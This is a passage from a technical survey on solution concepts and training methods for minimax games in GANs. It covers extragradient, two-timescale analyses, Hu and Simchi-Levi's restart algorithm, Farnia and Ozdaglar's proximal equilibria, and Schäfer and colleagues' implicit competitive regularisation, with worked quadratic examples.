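The GAN experiments with Follow-the-Ridge added a penalty of 0.0002 times the squared norm of the discriminator's weights to make B invertible. On a one-dimensional mixture with three peaks, GDA and extragradient missed peaks. Consensus optimisation, an earlier method that penalises the size of the gradients, found all three but had not converged after 50,000 iterations. Follow-the-Ridge found all three, its discriminator became flat, and its gradients nearly vanished. It also recovered the missing peaks when started from networks trained with GDA.

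Wang and colleagues then computed the eigenvalues that Berard and colleagues had left out. At the end point, the Schur complement had no negative eigenvalues and B had no positive ones, as a local minimax point requires. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a trained GAN can be at a minimax point, though the networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units each.

On MNIST, restricted to the digits 0 and 1, both networks' gradients shrank much faster than under GDA but did not vanish, and the samples were not noticeably better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network was too small to fit the data. In their two-dimensional mixture experiment, GDA captured every peak without converging. A method that solves the game better therefore need not produce a better generator.

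### How extragradient reaches a solution that GDA cannot

Neither correction is defined for −x² + xy, because B is zero there. Each extragradient step uses only two gradients, one at the current point and one at the trial point. On xy with both step sizes at 0.1, extragradient halves the distance to the solution about every 140 steps, while GDA doubles it in about the same number of steps.

For −x² + xy, GDA uses the slope −2x + y for the min player, and the −2x pushes x away from the solution at 0. The trial step raises y by α₂x, and the slope in x at the trial point is

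$$(\alpha_2 - 2 - 4\alpha_1)\,x + (1 + 2\alpha_1)\,y$$

If α₂ is greater than 2 + 4α₁, the coefficient of x is positive and the min player moves back towards 0. The max player's trial step has to be long enough to outweigh the min player's incentive to leave. If it is too long, the pair overshoots. Extragradient converges exactly when

$$\alpha_2(1 - 2\alpha_1 - \alpha_1\alpha_2) > 2 + 4\alpha_1$$

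With α₁ = 0.05, extragradient converges only if α₂ is between about 2.9 and 15.1. At α₂ = 10, the update's eigenvalues have an absolute value of about 0.95, so in the long run the distance to the solution shrinks by about 5% per step. With GDA and the same step sizes, the distance grows by about 26% per step. When extragradient starts from (1, 0), y still swings out to about 12 before the pair spirals in.

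On −x² + xy, equal step sizes always fail because both eigenvalues are then 1 + α + α², which exceeds 1 for any step size α (it is 1.11 when α = 0.1). Small steps also fail, because the max player's step size α₂ must be at least 2, however small α₁ is. Zhang and colleagues proved both failures and studied a variant in which the final update is only a fraction of the trial step. Reducing that fraction never makes a stable point unstable, and on −x² + xy it lowers the max player's minimum trial step from about 2 to about 1.

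The long step can cause divergence in the follower's other directions. Suppose the payoff is −x² + xy₁ − y₂²/2, where the max player controls both y₁ and y₂. The origin is a local minimax point. Each extragradient step multiplies y₂ by 1 − α₂ + α₂², which is below 1 only if α₂ < 1, but convergence in y₁ requires α₂ > 2. So extragradient cannot reach this solution with a single step size for the max player. A discriminator with millions of weights is likely to have both steep and flat directions.

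### Two-timescale extragradient

Chae and colleagues analysed extragradient with a large timescale ratio τ at points where B is singular. They found a third group of eigenvalues alongside GDA's fast and slow groups. These eigenvalues come from flat directions of y that interact with x, and for large τ they are close to ±iσ/√τ, where σ measures the strength of the interaction. They are almost purely imaginary, so they produce rotation. For the function xy, they are exactly imaginary at every ratio.

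This is why raising the ratio doesn't stabilize GDA, which is unstable when eigenvalues are purely imaginary. Extragradient's stable eigenvalues fill a peanut-shaped region that includes part of the imaginary axis on either side of zero. But the third group can also have small real parts that push the pair outwards. Chae and colleagues use s₀ to measure the worst such push relative to the rotation. For −(a/2)x² + cxy with a > 0, s₀ is a/(2c²), so it grows with the min player's incentive to leave (a) and falls with the strength of the interaction (c).

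Let L bound the size of the second derivatives everywhere. Chae and colleagues studied stationary points where the full table of second derivatives is nonsingular. They proved that such a point passes their refined second-derivative test and has s₀ < 1/(2L) exactly when, for large enough τ, extragradient is stable there for all max-player steps between some threshold and 1/L. The payoff −x²/10 + xy meets the condition, since s₀ is 0.1 and 1/(2L) is about 0.45, but −x² + xy does not, since s₀ is 1 and 1/(2L) is about 0.21. Extragradient with α₂ = 10 reaches the solution of −x² + xy only because this step is far above the limit of 1/L, which is about 0.41. The limit prevents steps that are too large in the steepest directions, and the example with y₁ and y₂ shows what can happen without it.

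They also proved that two-timescale extragradient avoids points that fail the refined test. For step sizes below about 0.62/L and a large enough timescale ratio, the set of starting points from which it converges to any one such point has volume zero. Their main guarantee for distant starts assumes a Minty condition, which requires a point z* such that the direction in which the players' gradients push them never points away from z*. With further assumptions, including that every point that isn't a local minimax point fails the test, the method then finds a local minimax point from almost every start. But Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* that the Minty condition implies that z* is a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover GANs without a Nash equilibrium, where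 a minimax method would be most useful.

### The open question of 2023

Gradient descent on an ordinary loss avoids strict saddle points from almost every starting point. In *Is There a First-Order Method that Only Converges to Local Minimax Optima?*, Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) asked whether a method that uses only values and gradients of f could similarly converge only to local minimax points in two-player games. They hoped a positive answer would help with mode collapse, which they attribute to training that solves the game in the wrong order and reaches a maximin point.

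Two-timescale extragradient reaches some local minimax points, but it can miss those with a large s₀. It can also stop at points that pass the refined test without being local minimax, such as (0, 0) in xy + y⁴.

Chae and colleagues also questioned the definition of a local minimax point. When the payoff is −x² + xy and y must stay between −1 and 1, the min player's worst case is −x² + |x|. This is negative when |x| > 1, so the min player does better far from 0 than at 0, yet (0, 0) is still a local minimax point. They argued that a quadratic payoff with no global minimax point shouldn't have a local one, and suggested an alternative in which the max player may respond only in directions where B is not flat. Under this rule (0, 0) is no longer a solution of −x² + xy, because y cannot respond at all, but it is still a solution of xy.

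The example is not decisive. If y is unrestricted, (0, 0) is the global solution of −x² + xy, and the alternative definition would exclude it. In ordinary minimisation, a local minimum can also be far above the global one, and this is not usually considered a fault in the definition of a local minimum.

### A method that compares payoffs

In November 2026, Hu and Simchi-Levi gave a partial positive answer for calm local minimax points at which the full Hessian is nonsingular. B, the max player's block of the Hessian, may be singular, so the origin of −x² + xy qualifies. Their algorithm combines a modified gradient step, a random test of the max player's position, and restarts.

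The gradient step adds an auxiliary variable v, which slowly follows y:

$$x \leftarrow x - \tfrac{\eta}{\tau}\nabla_x f, \qquad y \leftarrow y + \eta\big(\nabla_y f - s(y - v)\big), \qquad v \leftarrow v + \tfrac{\eta s}{\tau}(y - v)$$

Here η = 1/(4L) is the max player's step size and s sets how strongly v pulls on y. The pull gives the max player a maximum to converge to even where the payoff is flat in y. At the method's fixed points, y equals v and the pull is zero, so these points are the stationary points of f.

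On −x² + xy with a large ratio τ, y quickly settles at v + x/s. The slow updates then change x in proportion to (2 − 1/s)x − v and v in proportion to x, so the pair converges if s is below ½. Extragradient needed a long step to make the max player's response strong enough. Here a weak pull toward v does the same by letting y move further from v. The max player's step stays short, so steep directions such as y₂ cause no trouble.

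After the gradient step, the algorithm picks a random point within distance ℓ of the new y and compares the payoffs at the two points, with x fixed. It moves y to the random point only if the payoff there is higher by more than a margin,

$$\ell\sqrt{L\ell\,\big(\|\nabla f\| + s\|y - v\|\big)}$$

The gradient of xy + y⁴ is zero at (0, 0), but comparing function values can detect that y⁴ is higher nearby. The algorithm accepts a random move only if the gain exceeds a margin. This margin shrinks to zero as training settles, so any lasting gain eventually exceeds it. Hu and Simchi-Levi tested the margin on xy. Without it, the algorithm accepted a median of about 1,005 random moves in 2,000 iterations and never settled, while with it the algorithm accepted none and converged.

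Suitable values of s, τ and ℓ depend on the unknown solution, so the algorithm tries a sequence of scales γ, setting s = Lγ, τ = 1/γ² and ℓ = γ. A trial continues only while its steps shrink at a set geometric rate. If a step is too long, the algorithm discards it and restarts. The early restarts stay near the current point and halve γ each time. The number of these nearby trials depends on the gradient at the start, with up to 100 trials if that gradient's norm is a millionth of L. After that, the algorithm draws new starting points from a normal distribution around the original one, with a random scale each time.

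Hu and Simchi-Levi proved two theorems, both for payoffs without constraints whose second derivatives are continuous and never exceed L:

- **Local convergence.** Suppose a calm local minimax point has a nonsingular table of second derivatives. From every close enough start, the algorithm reaches it after finitely many restarts, and the distance then shrinks geometrically, whatever the random draws.
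- **Global convergence.** Suppose every stationary point has a nonsingular table, and at least one calm local minimax point exists. From any start that is not itself stationary, the algorithm converges to a calm local minimax point with probability one.

The second theorem rules out wrong limits such as the one in xy + y⁴. No earlier guarantee for first-order methods did this without assuming a strict solution or a Nash equilibrium. But the theorem does not bound the running time, and the random restarts could take extremely long. If the algorithm's state has 100 numbers, the chance that one draw lands within distance 1 of any given point is below 10⁻⁷⁹. The theorem is therefore compatible with the exponential lower bounds of Bernasconi and colleagues.

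Hu and Simchi-Levi tested their algorithm on payoffs of two to four variables, with fixed settings and no restarts. One payoff was x²/2 + xy + p(y), where p is a bounded function that behaves like a multiple of y⁴ near 0. It has solutions near (0.28, −0.28) and (−0.28, 0.28), and a stationary point at (0, 0) that is not a solution. From 30 starts near (0, 0), their algorithm approached the solutions, while two versions of extragradient approached (0, 0). When they removed the comparison from their algorithm, it also approached (0, 0).

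Extragradient oscillated on a second payoff, which included the terms −x²/2 + xy. This is unsurprising, because these terms require a max-player step above 1, and Hu and Simchi-Levi used 1/36. A much longer step would not have been safe, since their bound L for this payoff was 9.

### Guarantees for stationary points only

Other recent work seeks only an approximately stationary point, and the algorithms need not start near one. Researchers first proved such results under a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition or its generalisation, a Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) condition. These conditions bound the gap between the max player's payoff and its highest possible payoff by a power of the gradient norm, so any point where the max player's gradient is zero is a global maximum for that player. The conditions fail when the payoff of a discriminator or an attack has several separate peaks.

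Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*, require the max player's slope to be large enough relative to what it could still gain, but only when its payoff is already close to the best possible for the current x. The region where this condition holds may shrink as x approaches a stationary point of the worst-case function. In one example, the payoff is −(1 − y²)² + x(1 − y²)³ plus terms in x alone, with x between 1 and 2 and y between −1 and 1. At x = 2 and y = 1, the max player's slope is zero, but it would gain 1 by moving to y = 0. The condition would fail if it had to hold for every y, but the local version holds because it excludes points so far below the maximum.

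Their method takes gradient steps from the previous response to find a near-best response, then updates x. In favourable cases, including this example, it needs about 1/ε² gradients for a tolerance ε, the same as gradient descent in minimisation up to logarithmic factors. It is designed to find a stationary point of the worst-case function, which is more informative than a point where both players' gradients are zero. But as Dong and colleagues note, the max player must start near its global best response, and nobody can check that in a neural network.

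In a follow-up paper, *A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization*, Lu and Wang (2025) allow complicated constraints on the max player. They add a copy of the max player's variable so they can replace each constraint with a simpler convex one, and they assume the local KL condition for this enlarged problem. The complexity bounds stay the same.

Dong and colleagues drop the requirement that the max player be near a maximum. They define a gap G(x, y) as the most the max player could gain by moving, minus a penalty of p/2 times the squared distance moved. For p large enough, G is zero exactly when the max player's gradient is zero. They run gradient descent on f + ρG over both x and y, for a large enough constant ρ. Both players then lower the same quantity, which provides a measure of progress that two-player games normally lack.

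The method needs about 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. It assumes that the relevant values of x and y stay within a bounded region and that, roughly, the max player's slope changes in proportion to its distance from a stationary point. The second assumption holds if B is nonsingular wherever the max player's slope is zero. Because B may have either sign, the max player may end at a minimum or a saddle point. One of the paper's examples has a stationary point where the payoff is 0, although the max player could raise it to 12.5 by moving. A classifier trained to such a point would appear robust to the attack used in training but be vulnerable to a better one.

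### What is still missing for neural networks

Every guarantee for reaching minimax points assumes some form of nonsingularity, and neural networks often violate it. In a network with ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. A stationary point therefore usually belongs to a continuous family of equivalent points, along which the matrix of second derivatives is singular. Convergence is still possible in some singular cases. In a quadratic example from Chae and colleagues, extragradient converges to a line of local minimax points, but this result relies on the Minty condition. A weight penalty like the one Wang and colleagues used removes this rescaling symmetry, but it also changes the game. Hu and Simchi-Levi also need L to bound the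 second derivatives everywhere, and in a deep network these can grow without limit as the weights grow.

Noise causes a different problem for each method. Trainers estimate gradients from small batches of data, and Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff allow for this if the estimates are right on average. But the Stackelberg gradient contains B⁻¹, and the inverse of a noisy estimate of B is generally not right on average, even if the estimate of B is. In Hu and Simchi-Levi's algorithm, the margin shrinks towards zero near a solution but the noise in a comparison between two batch losses does not, so many random moves would pass the test by chance. Hu and Simchi-Levi list the choice of margins and sample sizes under noise as an open problem.

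The methods that need the least computation per step also have the least evidence on neural networks. Extragradient computes two gradients per step, and Hu and Simchi-Levi's algorithm computes one gradient and two payoff values. The latter compares the payoff before and after a random move in y, which reveals little when y has a million dimensions. If the payoff rises from the current point in one direction of y and falls in all the others, a random move lies almost entirely in those other directions. It therefore nearly always lowers the payoff, and the algorithm stays where it is. The algorithm is still guaranteed to escape eventually, but this could take far longer than any training run.

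## Proximal equilibrium, a notion between Nash and minimax

GANs that make good images fail the frozen-discriminator test because a generator can easily fool a discriminator that has stopped learning. Testing against a discriminator that responds optimally to every generator would be fairer, but nobody can compute those responses. Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed an equilibrium between these extremes, in which the discriminator may re-optimise after the generator moves, with a penalty that grows with its distance from where it was.

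### The proximal objective

Let y be the max player's position before the min player moves and ỹ its position afterwards. The proximal objective is

$$f_\lambda(x, y) = \max_{\tilde y}\; f(x, \tilde y) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\tilde y - y\|^2$$

where λ sets the price of moving. A λ-proximal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoff f_λ. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that, for positive λ, a pair (x*, y*) qualifies exactly when, for every x and y,

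$$f(x^*, y) \le f(x^*, y^*) \le f_\lambda(x, y^*)$$

So y* must be a best response to x*, and the min player must be unable to gain by moving away from x* when the max player makes its best reply under a penalty for moving away from y*.

If λ is 0, there is no penalty for moving away from y*, so f_λ(x, y*) equals the worst-case function φ(x) and the condition defines a global minimax point. As λ goes to infinity, the penalty prevents any move, f_λ(x, y*) falls to f(x, y*), and the condition defines a Nash equilibrium. Raising λ never increases f_λ, so a pair that satisfies the condition at one λ also satisfies it at every smaller one. The set of equilibria therefore shrinks as λ grows, from the global minimax points to the Nash equilibria.

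In the running example, −x² + 4xy − y², suppose the max player starts at y = 0. Its best reply to x is ỹ = 2x/(1 + λ/2), which gives

$$f_\lambda(x, 0) = x^2\left(\frac{4}{1 + \lambda/2} - 1\right)$$

This is never negative when λ is at most 6, so (0, 0) is a proximal equilibrium exactly for those values. When λ is above 6, the max player's reply is too small to stop the min player from moving away from (0, 0).

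The limit of 6 depends on the units of the max player's variable. Writing the same game in terms of w = y/2 raises the limit to 24. The limit also depends on how the penalty is written. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?*, the conference version of the work, use λ instead of λ/2 as the penalty coefficient, which halves the limit to 3.

The same calculation at (0, 0) for other quadratic payoffs gives these limits, next to the timescale ratio that GDA needs there for very small steps:

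| Payoff | Largest λ | Ratio for GDA |
|---|---|---|
| xy | no limit | none works |
| −x² + 4xy − y² | 6 | above 1 |
| −100x² + 30xy − y² | 2.5 | above 100 |
| −x² + xy | ½ | none works |

A high limit does not mean that training will converge. The payoff xy passes at every λ because it has a Nash equilibrium, yet GDA spirals away from that equilibrium. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this payoff to illustrate that, in general, the existence of an equilibrium gives no control over the training dynamics.

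### What a positive λ rules out

Any positive λ excludes some global minimax points. If x is unconstrained, the payoff's gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and the max player's penalised problem has a solution for every x, then at a proximal equilibrium y* is the only solution to the penalised problem at x*. Danskin's theorem therefore applies, and the point must be stationary, which a global minimax point need not be.

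If the min player moves by δ, the distance r that the max player moves in reply is also at most a constant times δ, because the penalty λr²/2 cannot exceed f(x, ỹ) − f(x*, ỹ), which is at most Lrδ + Lδ²/2. A proximal equilibrium with positive λ is therefore both a global minimax point and a calm local minimax point, as Ma and colleagues define the term.

Some games have no proximal equilibrium for any positive λ. One example is the game with payoff −y⁴/4 + y²/2 − xy, whose global minimax points, (0, 1) and (0, −1), are not stationary. If the min player moves from (0, 1) to a small positive x, the payoff near y = 1 drops by about x. The max player could gain about 2x by moving near y = −1, but the proximal penalty for that move is about 2λ. When x is small enough, the penalty exceeds the gain, so the max player stays near y = 1 and the min player benefits from its move.

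### The theorems for Wasserstein GANs

For GANs, Farnia and Ozdaglar measure the distance between two discriminators by comparing their slopes with respect to the input, averaged over real samples s:

$$\|\tilde D - D\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\|\nabla \tilde D(s) - \nabla D(s)\|^2\big]$$

This is a Sobolev semi-norm. Its advantage is that two sets of weights that compute the same function are at distance zero, so the result doesn't depend on how the network represents the function. But it is computed only on real samples. The discriminator can change its scores without penalty where there are no real samples, and a generator's bad images may lie exactly there. In that case even a large λ doesn't constrain the discriminator's response.

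Their first existence theorem concerns the Wasserstein GAN based on squared distance. Under the best discriminator D, its payoff is the lowest average cost of moving the real samples onto the generated ones, where the cost of moving a sample from s to s′ is ½‖s − s′‖². The optimal plan moves each s to s − ∇D(s). The worst-case function is therefore half the squared Sobolev norm of D, and the best generator is the one whose best discriminator has the smallest norm.

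Suppose the set of best discriminators, one for each generator in the family, is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Let D* be the member with the smallest norm. In a convex set, the squared norm of any other member D exceeds that of D* by at least ‖D − D*‖². So if the generator moves away from the optimum, the discriminator can switch from D* to the new generator's best discriminator D, incur a penalty of ½‖D − D*‖², and still get at least its old payoff. The best generator and D* are then a proximal equilibrium with λ = 1. If the transport cost is η/2 times the squared distance, the theorem gives λ = 1/η.

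The earlier example of a GAN without a Nash equilibrium, with real samples 2z and generated samples wz + u, satisfies the convexity condition. The best generator is again w = 1 and u = 0, and under squared distance the best discriminator against it is s²/4. If the generator shifts its samples by u and the discriminator replies with s²/4 + bs, the payoff is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 u^2 - (u + b)^2$$

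With b = 0, any shift u in the generator's samples lowers the payoff. If the discriminator's reply is penalized by λb²/2, the discriminator's best choice is b = −2u/(2 + λ), and the generator gains nothing from the shift as long as λ is at most 2. With quadratic discriminators and real samples σz, the upper limit on λ is σ/(σ − 1), which approaches the theorem's value of 1 as σ grows. So the theorem's value cannot be raised in general.

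The convexity condition is implausible for image generators. Given two generators from the same family, the optimal transport plans match each real photograph to one image from each generator. Convexity requires some generator in the family to produce the pixel-by-pixel averages of these pairs, which look like double exposures. A family whose generators produce only sharp pictures fails this condition. The theorem also assumes that the discriminator can be any function that the squared-distance problem allows, but no particular network can represent all of these functions.

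The second theorem covers the ordinary Wasserstein GAN, where the transport cost is the distance itself. It requires a similar convexity condition, and the optimal transport plan for every generator in the family must move every real sample by at least η/2. Under these conditions, the best generator is part of an η-proximal equilibrium. The second condition fails if the plan for any generator leaves even one real sample in place.

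It fails in the example above. Against the best generator, the optimal transport plan moves s to s/2, so a sample at 0 stays where it is. The game has no proximal equilibrium in the Sobolev norm for any positive λ. The best discriminator is D*(s) = |s|. If the generator shifts its samples by a small u, it lowers the payoff by about 0.4u² before the discriminator responds. Without the penalty, the discriminator's best response would reverse its slope between 0 and 2u, but with the penalty it recovers only about 0.27u³/λ. This is less than it lost whenever u is below about 1.5λ, so the generator always gains from a small enough shift.

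For small λ, the generator's best shift is about λ and gains it about 0.13λ². With λ = 0.1, that is 0.0013, compared with a payoff of 0.80. Farnia and Ozdaglar's claim that proximal equilibria exist for Wasserstein GANs therefore holds under their conditions but not for every such game, though in this example the exact equilibrium fails only by this small margin. They offer no existence theorem for the original GAN.

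### The frozen-discriminator test with a price on moving

Farnia and Ozdaglar then repeated their frozen-discriminator test with the proximal objective and λ = 0.1, using the same three kinds of GAN and the same two datasets. At each generator step, they started from the frozen discriminator, ran 50 steps of Adam on the penalised problem, and used the resulting discriminator to compute the generator's gradient.

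In five of the six runs, the payoff and the images changed little. In the sixth, a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty on CelebA, the payoff still fell, but only a third as much as in the original test. Farnia and Ozdaglar concluded that GANs can converge to local proximal equilibria.

The word "local" matters, because their definition is global: it compares x* with every other x, and y* with every other y. The generator's optimiser explored only the neighbourhood of the trained weights, and 50 steps of Adam find an approximate reply, which may be far from the best one. A natural local version, with distance measured on the weights, would use the second derivatives A, B and C at a stationary point and require

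$$A + C(\lambda I - B)^{-1}C^\top \succeq 0$$

along with a local maximum in y. At λ = 0 the left-hand side is the Schur complement, and as λ grows it approaches A. Farnia and Ozdaglar did not compute these matrices.

Little drift is also weak evidence for any kind of equilibrium. In the one-dimensional Wasserstein example, the pair is not a proximal equilibrium at λ = 0.1, but the generator could gain only about 0.0013 by a small shift, which would not be visible in a plot of a noisy GAN loss. The test does show that letting the discriminator respond a little prevents the collapse seen in the original test. That result fits a minimax point better than a Nash equilibrium, but it would be equally consistent with a GAN that was still moving slowly or circling.

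### Proximal training

If trained GANs end near proximal equilibria, a trainer might aim for one directly. Farnia and Ozdaglar's proximal training repeats two steps:

1. Starting from the current discriminator, take several gradient steps that raise the payoff minus λ/2 times the squared Sobolev distance from the current discriminator.
2. Keep the new discriminator and take one ordinary gradient step for the generator against it.

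The generator that minimises the worst case stays the same, because a max player that can choose its starting point y freely can start at the best y and avoid the penalty for moving. In the running example, with λ = 0.1 and the max player solving its problem exactly, training from (1, 0) first moves y to about 1.9. The slope in x is then about 5.6, so a descent step with step size 0.1 takes x to 0.44.

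This method can converge to a point that is not a proximal equilibrium. With λ = 8 and the same step size, it still converges to (0, 0), which is a proximal equilibrium only up to λ = 6. The discriminator keeps its new position after each round, so its small moves add up and the penalty only slows it down.

Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that the penalised problem has a single peak, which gradient steps find quickly, if λ is large enough relative to how fast the payoff's gradient changes with the discriminator's weights. But a large λ may leave the game without an equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the squared distance is strongly convex in the weights. ReLU networks violate this assumption because their weights can be rescaled without changing the function they compute, so many different weights are at distance zero from each other.

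On CIFAR-10 they compared Inception scores, where higher is better, for networks of two widths:

| GAN | Width | Ordinary training | Proximal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, weight clipping | 64 | 4.16 ± 0.15 | 4.56 ± 0.19 |
| Wasserstein, weight clipping | 128 | 2.52 ± 0.12 | 4.23 ± 0.15 |
| Original, spectral normalisation | 64 | 5.12 ± 0.25 | 5.72 ± 0.22 |
| Original, spectral normalisation | 128 | 5.62 ± 0.23 | 6.12 ± 0.22 |

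All four scores rose by more than the spreads, but the comparison is weak because proximal training used 20 discriminator steps per generator step and ordinary training used 5. No control run took 20 steps without the penalty, so some or all of the gain could come from the extra steps. The largest gain, from 2.52 to 4.23, was on the wider network, where ordinary training was failing and scored far worse than on the narrow one. Farnia and Ozdaglar don't explain what the spreads measure. If they follow the usual practice for Inception scores, the spreads describe variation between batches of images from one trained model, not between training runs.

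The baselines were also poor for their time. Berard and colleagues' GANs, trained on the same dataset without a proximal penalty, scored 7.33 and 7.65. The experiment is small by present standards, with four-layer networks and 32×32-pixel images. It gives a reason to try the penalty but no evidence that the penalty would improve a strong GAN.

### Later uses up to 2026

The most direct follow-up turned the idea into a measuring tool. A GAN's loss curves reveal little about its progress, so researchers had proposed the duality gap, φ(x) minus the lowest payoff any generator could reach against the current discriminator. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In the running example it is infinite at (0, 0), because the payoff −x² has no lower limit. Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, replaced f with f_λ:

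$$\mathrm{gap}_\lambda(x, y) = \phi(x) - \min_{x'} f_\lambda(x', y)$$

This gap is zero at a proximal equilibrium, so it is zero at (0, 0) for every λ up to 6. Since f_λ is never above φ, the gap is at least φ(x) minus the lowest value of φ, so a small gap means the generator is nearly optimal.

Sidheekh and colleagues tracked both gaps while training a Wasserstein GAN and a spectrally normalised GAN on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, with λ = 0.1. The proximal gap settled near zero, while the ordinary gap did not reflect the progress of training. For the Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10, the proximal gap correlated at 0.74 with FID, a standard measure of the difference between real and generated images, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary gap. On CelebA the correlations were 0.70 and 0.26.

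They also varied λ from 0.01 to 1,000,000 at the end of training. The gap stayed near zero up to λ = 1 on all three datasets. It rose sharply beyond about 10 on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, but only beyond about 10,000 on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST GAN was much closer to a Nash equilibrium. This is the best use of the hierarchy so far, because it places a trained model on a scale between minimax and Nash. The scale is rough, though, because the gap looks too small if the search misses the best discriminator or the best rival generator, and either failure is likely in a neural network. Values of λ are also hard to compare across GANs. Sidheekh and colleagues left the choice of λ open and relied on a guarantee that proximal equilibria exist, which holds only under Farnia and Ozdaglar's conditions.

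Otherwise the concept has had little influence. The tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) repeats the definition. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022) presents another GAN without a Nash equilibrium, but suggests enlarging the family of generators so that the generator's error can reach zero. This would restore the Nash equilibrium without a new solution concept, but it would not help people who deliberately restrict their generators.

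Recent GAN research still mostly aims for Nash equilibria. *Asymmetric regularization mechanism for GAN training with Variational Inequalities* (Giagtzoglou, Winands and Franci, 2026) adds a penalty to the discriminator alone and proves convergence to a Nash equilibrium, assuming that the payoff is convex in the generator's weights and concave in the discriminator's. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) proves local convergence to a Nash equilibrium in a toy GAN. *UCD* (2025) tries to reduce the distance from Nash equilibrium, which it measures by how well the discriminator works as a classifier. By contrast, the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) models such games as Stackelberg games, the λ = 0 case of proximal equilibrium. *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (2025) introduces proximal correlated equilibria for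 players who learn over repeated rounds, which is a different notion despite the similar name.

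## Points that are stable only while both players learn

Nash, minimax and proximal equilibria all require the discriminator to be a best response to the generator, at least among nearby choices. Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2020), in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, argue that the discriminators of good GANs are typically not best responses. They argue that training settles near a good generator because both networks are learning at once, and that the discriminator would move away if the generator stopped learning.

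### The GAN dilemma

Schäfer and colleagues argue that the usual explanation of GANs fails whether or not the trainer restricts the discriminator. In that explanation, the best discriminator measures a distance between the real and generated data, and the generator learns to reduce that distance.

If the discriminator is unrestricted, it can score every image in the finite training set near 1 and everything else near 0. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at its maximum, log 2, and the payoff of the original GAN is −log 4 + 2 log 2 = 0. The worst-case function therefore has the same value for a generator that produces noise as for one that produces convincing faces. The Wasserstein payoff is even less informative without its limit on the discriminator, because doubling every score doubles the payoff, which makes the worst case infinite.

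One reply is that a network cannot compute every function, so the discriminator is never unrestricted. Schäfer and colleagues answer that modern networks can fit even random data, and that their own discriminators came close to perfect accuracy when trained against a fixed generator.

The trainer can instead restrict the discriminator, for instance by requiring similar images to get similar scores. This requires a measure of similarity, and most Wasserstein GANs use the distance between pixel values. Schäfer and colleagues show three pairs of photographs in which the pair with the largest pixel distance looks identical. One image in that pair is a slightly warped copy of the other, and because the texture is rough, the warp puts dark pixels where bright ones were. They also cite Chen, Telgarsky and colleagues (2019), who trained a generator with an explicit optimal transport solver. The generator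 came closer to the data in Wasserstein distance than a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, but its images looked worse.

The first half of the dilemma is stronger than the second, which shows only that pixel distance ranks photographs badly. Pixel distance could still be good enough to limit a discriminator's slopes.

Schäfer and colleagues think the discriminator network itself contains the missing measure of similarity, since neural networks classify images far better than methods based on hand-written distances. A fully trained discriminator can't supply this measure because its scores no longer reflect image quality, so the researchers look to the period when both networks are learning. They define implicit competitive regularisation as the appearance of stable points or regions that exist when both players train simultaneously but not when one trains against a fixed opponent.

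### A worst choice that attracts training

Their example is

$$f(x, y) = x^2 + 10xy + y^2$$

The only stationary point is (0, 0). With x fixed at 0, the payoff is y², so y = 0 is the max player's worst choice. If the max player trains alone with a step size of 0.01, y's distance from 0 grows by 2% per step and doubles every 35 steps.

If both players train, with step sizes of 0.09 for x and 0.01 for y, one step of GDA is

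$$x_{t+1} = 0.82\,x_t - 0.9\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.1\,x_t + 1.02\,y_t$$

The determinant of this update is 0.9264 and its eigenvalues are complex, so each eigenvalue has an absolute value of √0.9264, about 0.96. The pair spirals toward (0, 0), getting about 4% closer per step in the long run.

The interaction term 10xy is responsible. Suppose the max player moves from 0 to 0.1, which raises the payoff by 0.01. The slope in x is now 1, so the min player lowers x. Its best reply is x = −0.5, where the payoff is −0.24, so the max player stands to lose 24 times what it gained. At that point the slope in y is −4.8, so the max player lowers y again. Schäfer and colleagues describe this as the max player avoiding a counterattack.

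The min player has to be fast enough to deliver the counterattack. For step sizes below 1, GDA converges on this payoff exactly when

$$\frac{1}{\eta_y} - \frac{1}{\eta_x} > 48$$

where ηₓ and ηᵧ are the two step sizes. With ηᵧ = 0.01, the min player's step must be above about 0.019. With equal steps the left-hand side is zero, so GDA always diverges, by about 4% per step when both are 0.03. If the players swap step sizes, so that y has the 0.09, the distance grows by about 12% per step.

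This is the reverse of the earlier results on the timescale ratio, where a fast max player made minimax points stable, because (0, 0) solves the game in the opposite order. If the max player leads, the min player replies with x = −5y, the payoff is −24y², and the max player does best at y = 0. So (0, 0) is the global maximin point, while the minimax problem has no solution because the max player can make y² as large as it likes. Chae and colleagues attribute mode collapse to training that reaches a maximin point. Stability under simultaneous training therefore doesn't by itself indicate a good generator, and Schäfer and colleagues need a separate argument for why training should favour good generators.

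### Freezing the generator

To check whether a real GAN behaves like the example, Schäfer and colleagues trained one on MNIST for 9,000 iterations, with the same learning rate for both networks, until it produced good images. They then froze the generator and kept training the discriminator, whose loss fell rapidly to near zero. When they instead kept training both networks from the same checkpoint, the losses and image quality stayed roughly stable. Over the same number of iterations, the discriminator's weights and its scores on 1,000 reference images moved further from the checkpoint when it trained alone than when it trained with the generator.

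In a second test, they trained the generator against the over-trained discriminator. That discriminator's loss rose rapidly within a few iterations, whereas the checkpoint discriminator's loss rose slowly. So the over-trained discriminator had gained its near-perfect accuracy by becoming easy to fool, much as the max player in the example becomes easy to exploit by moving away from 0.

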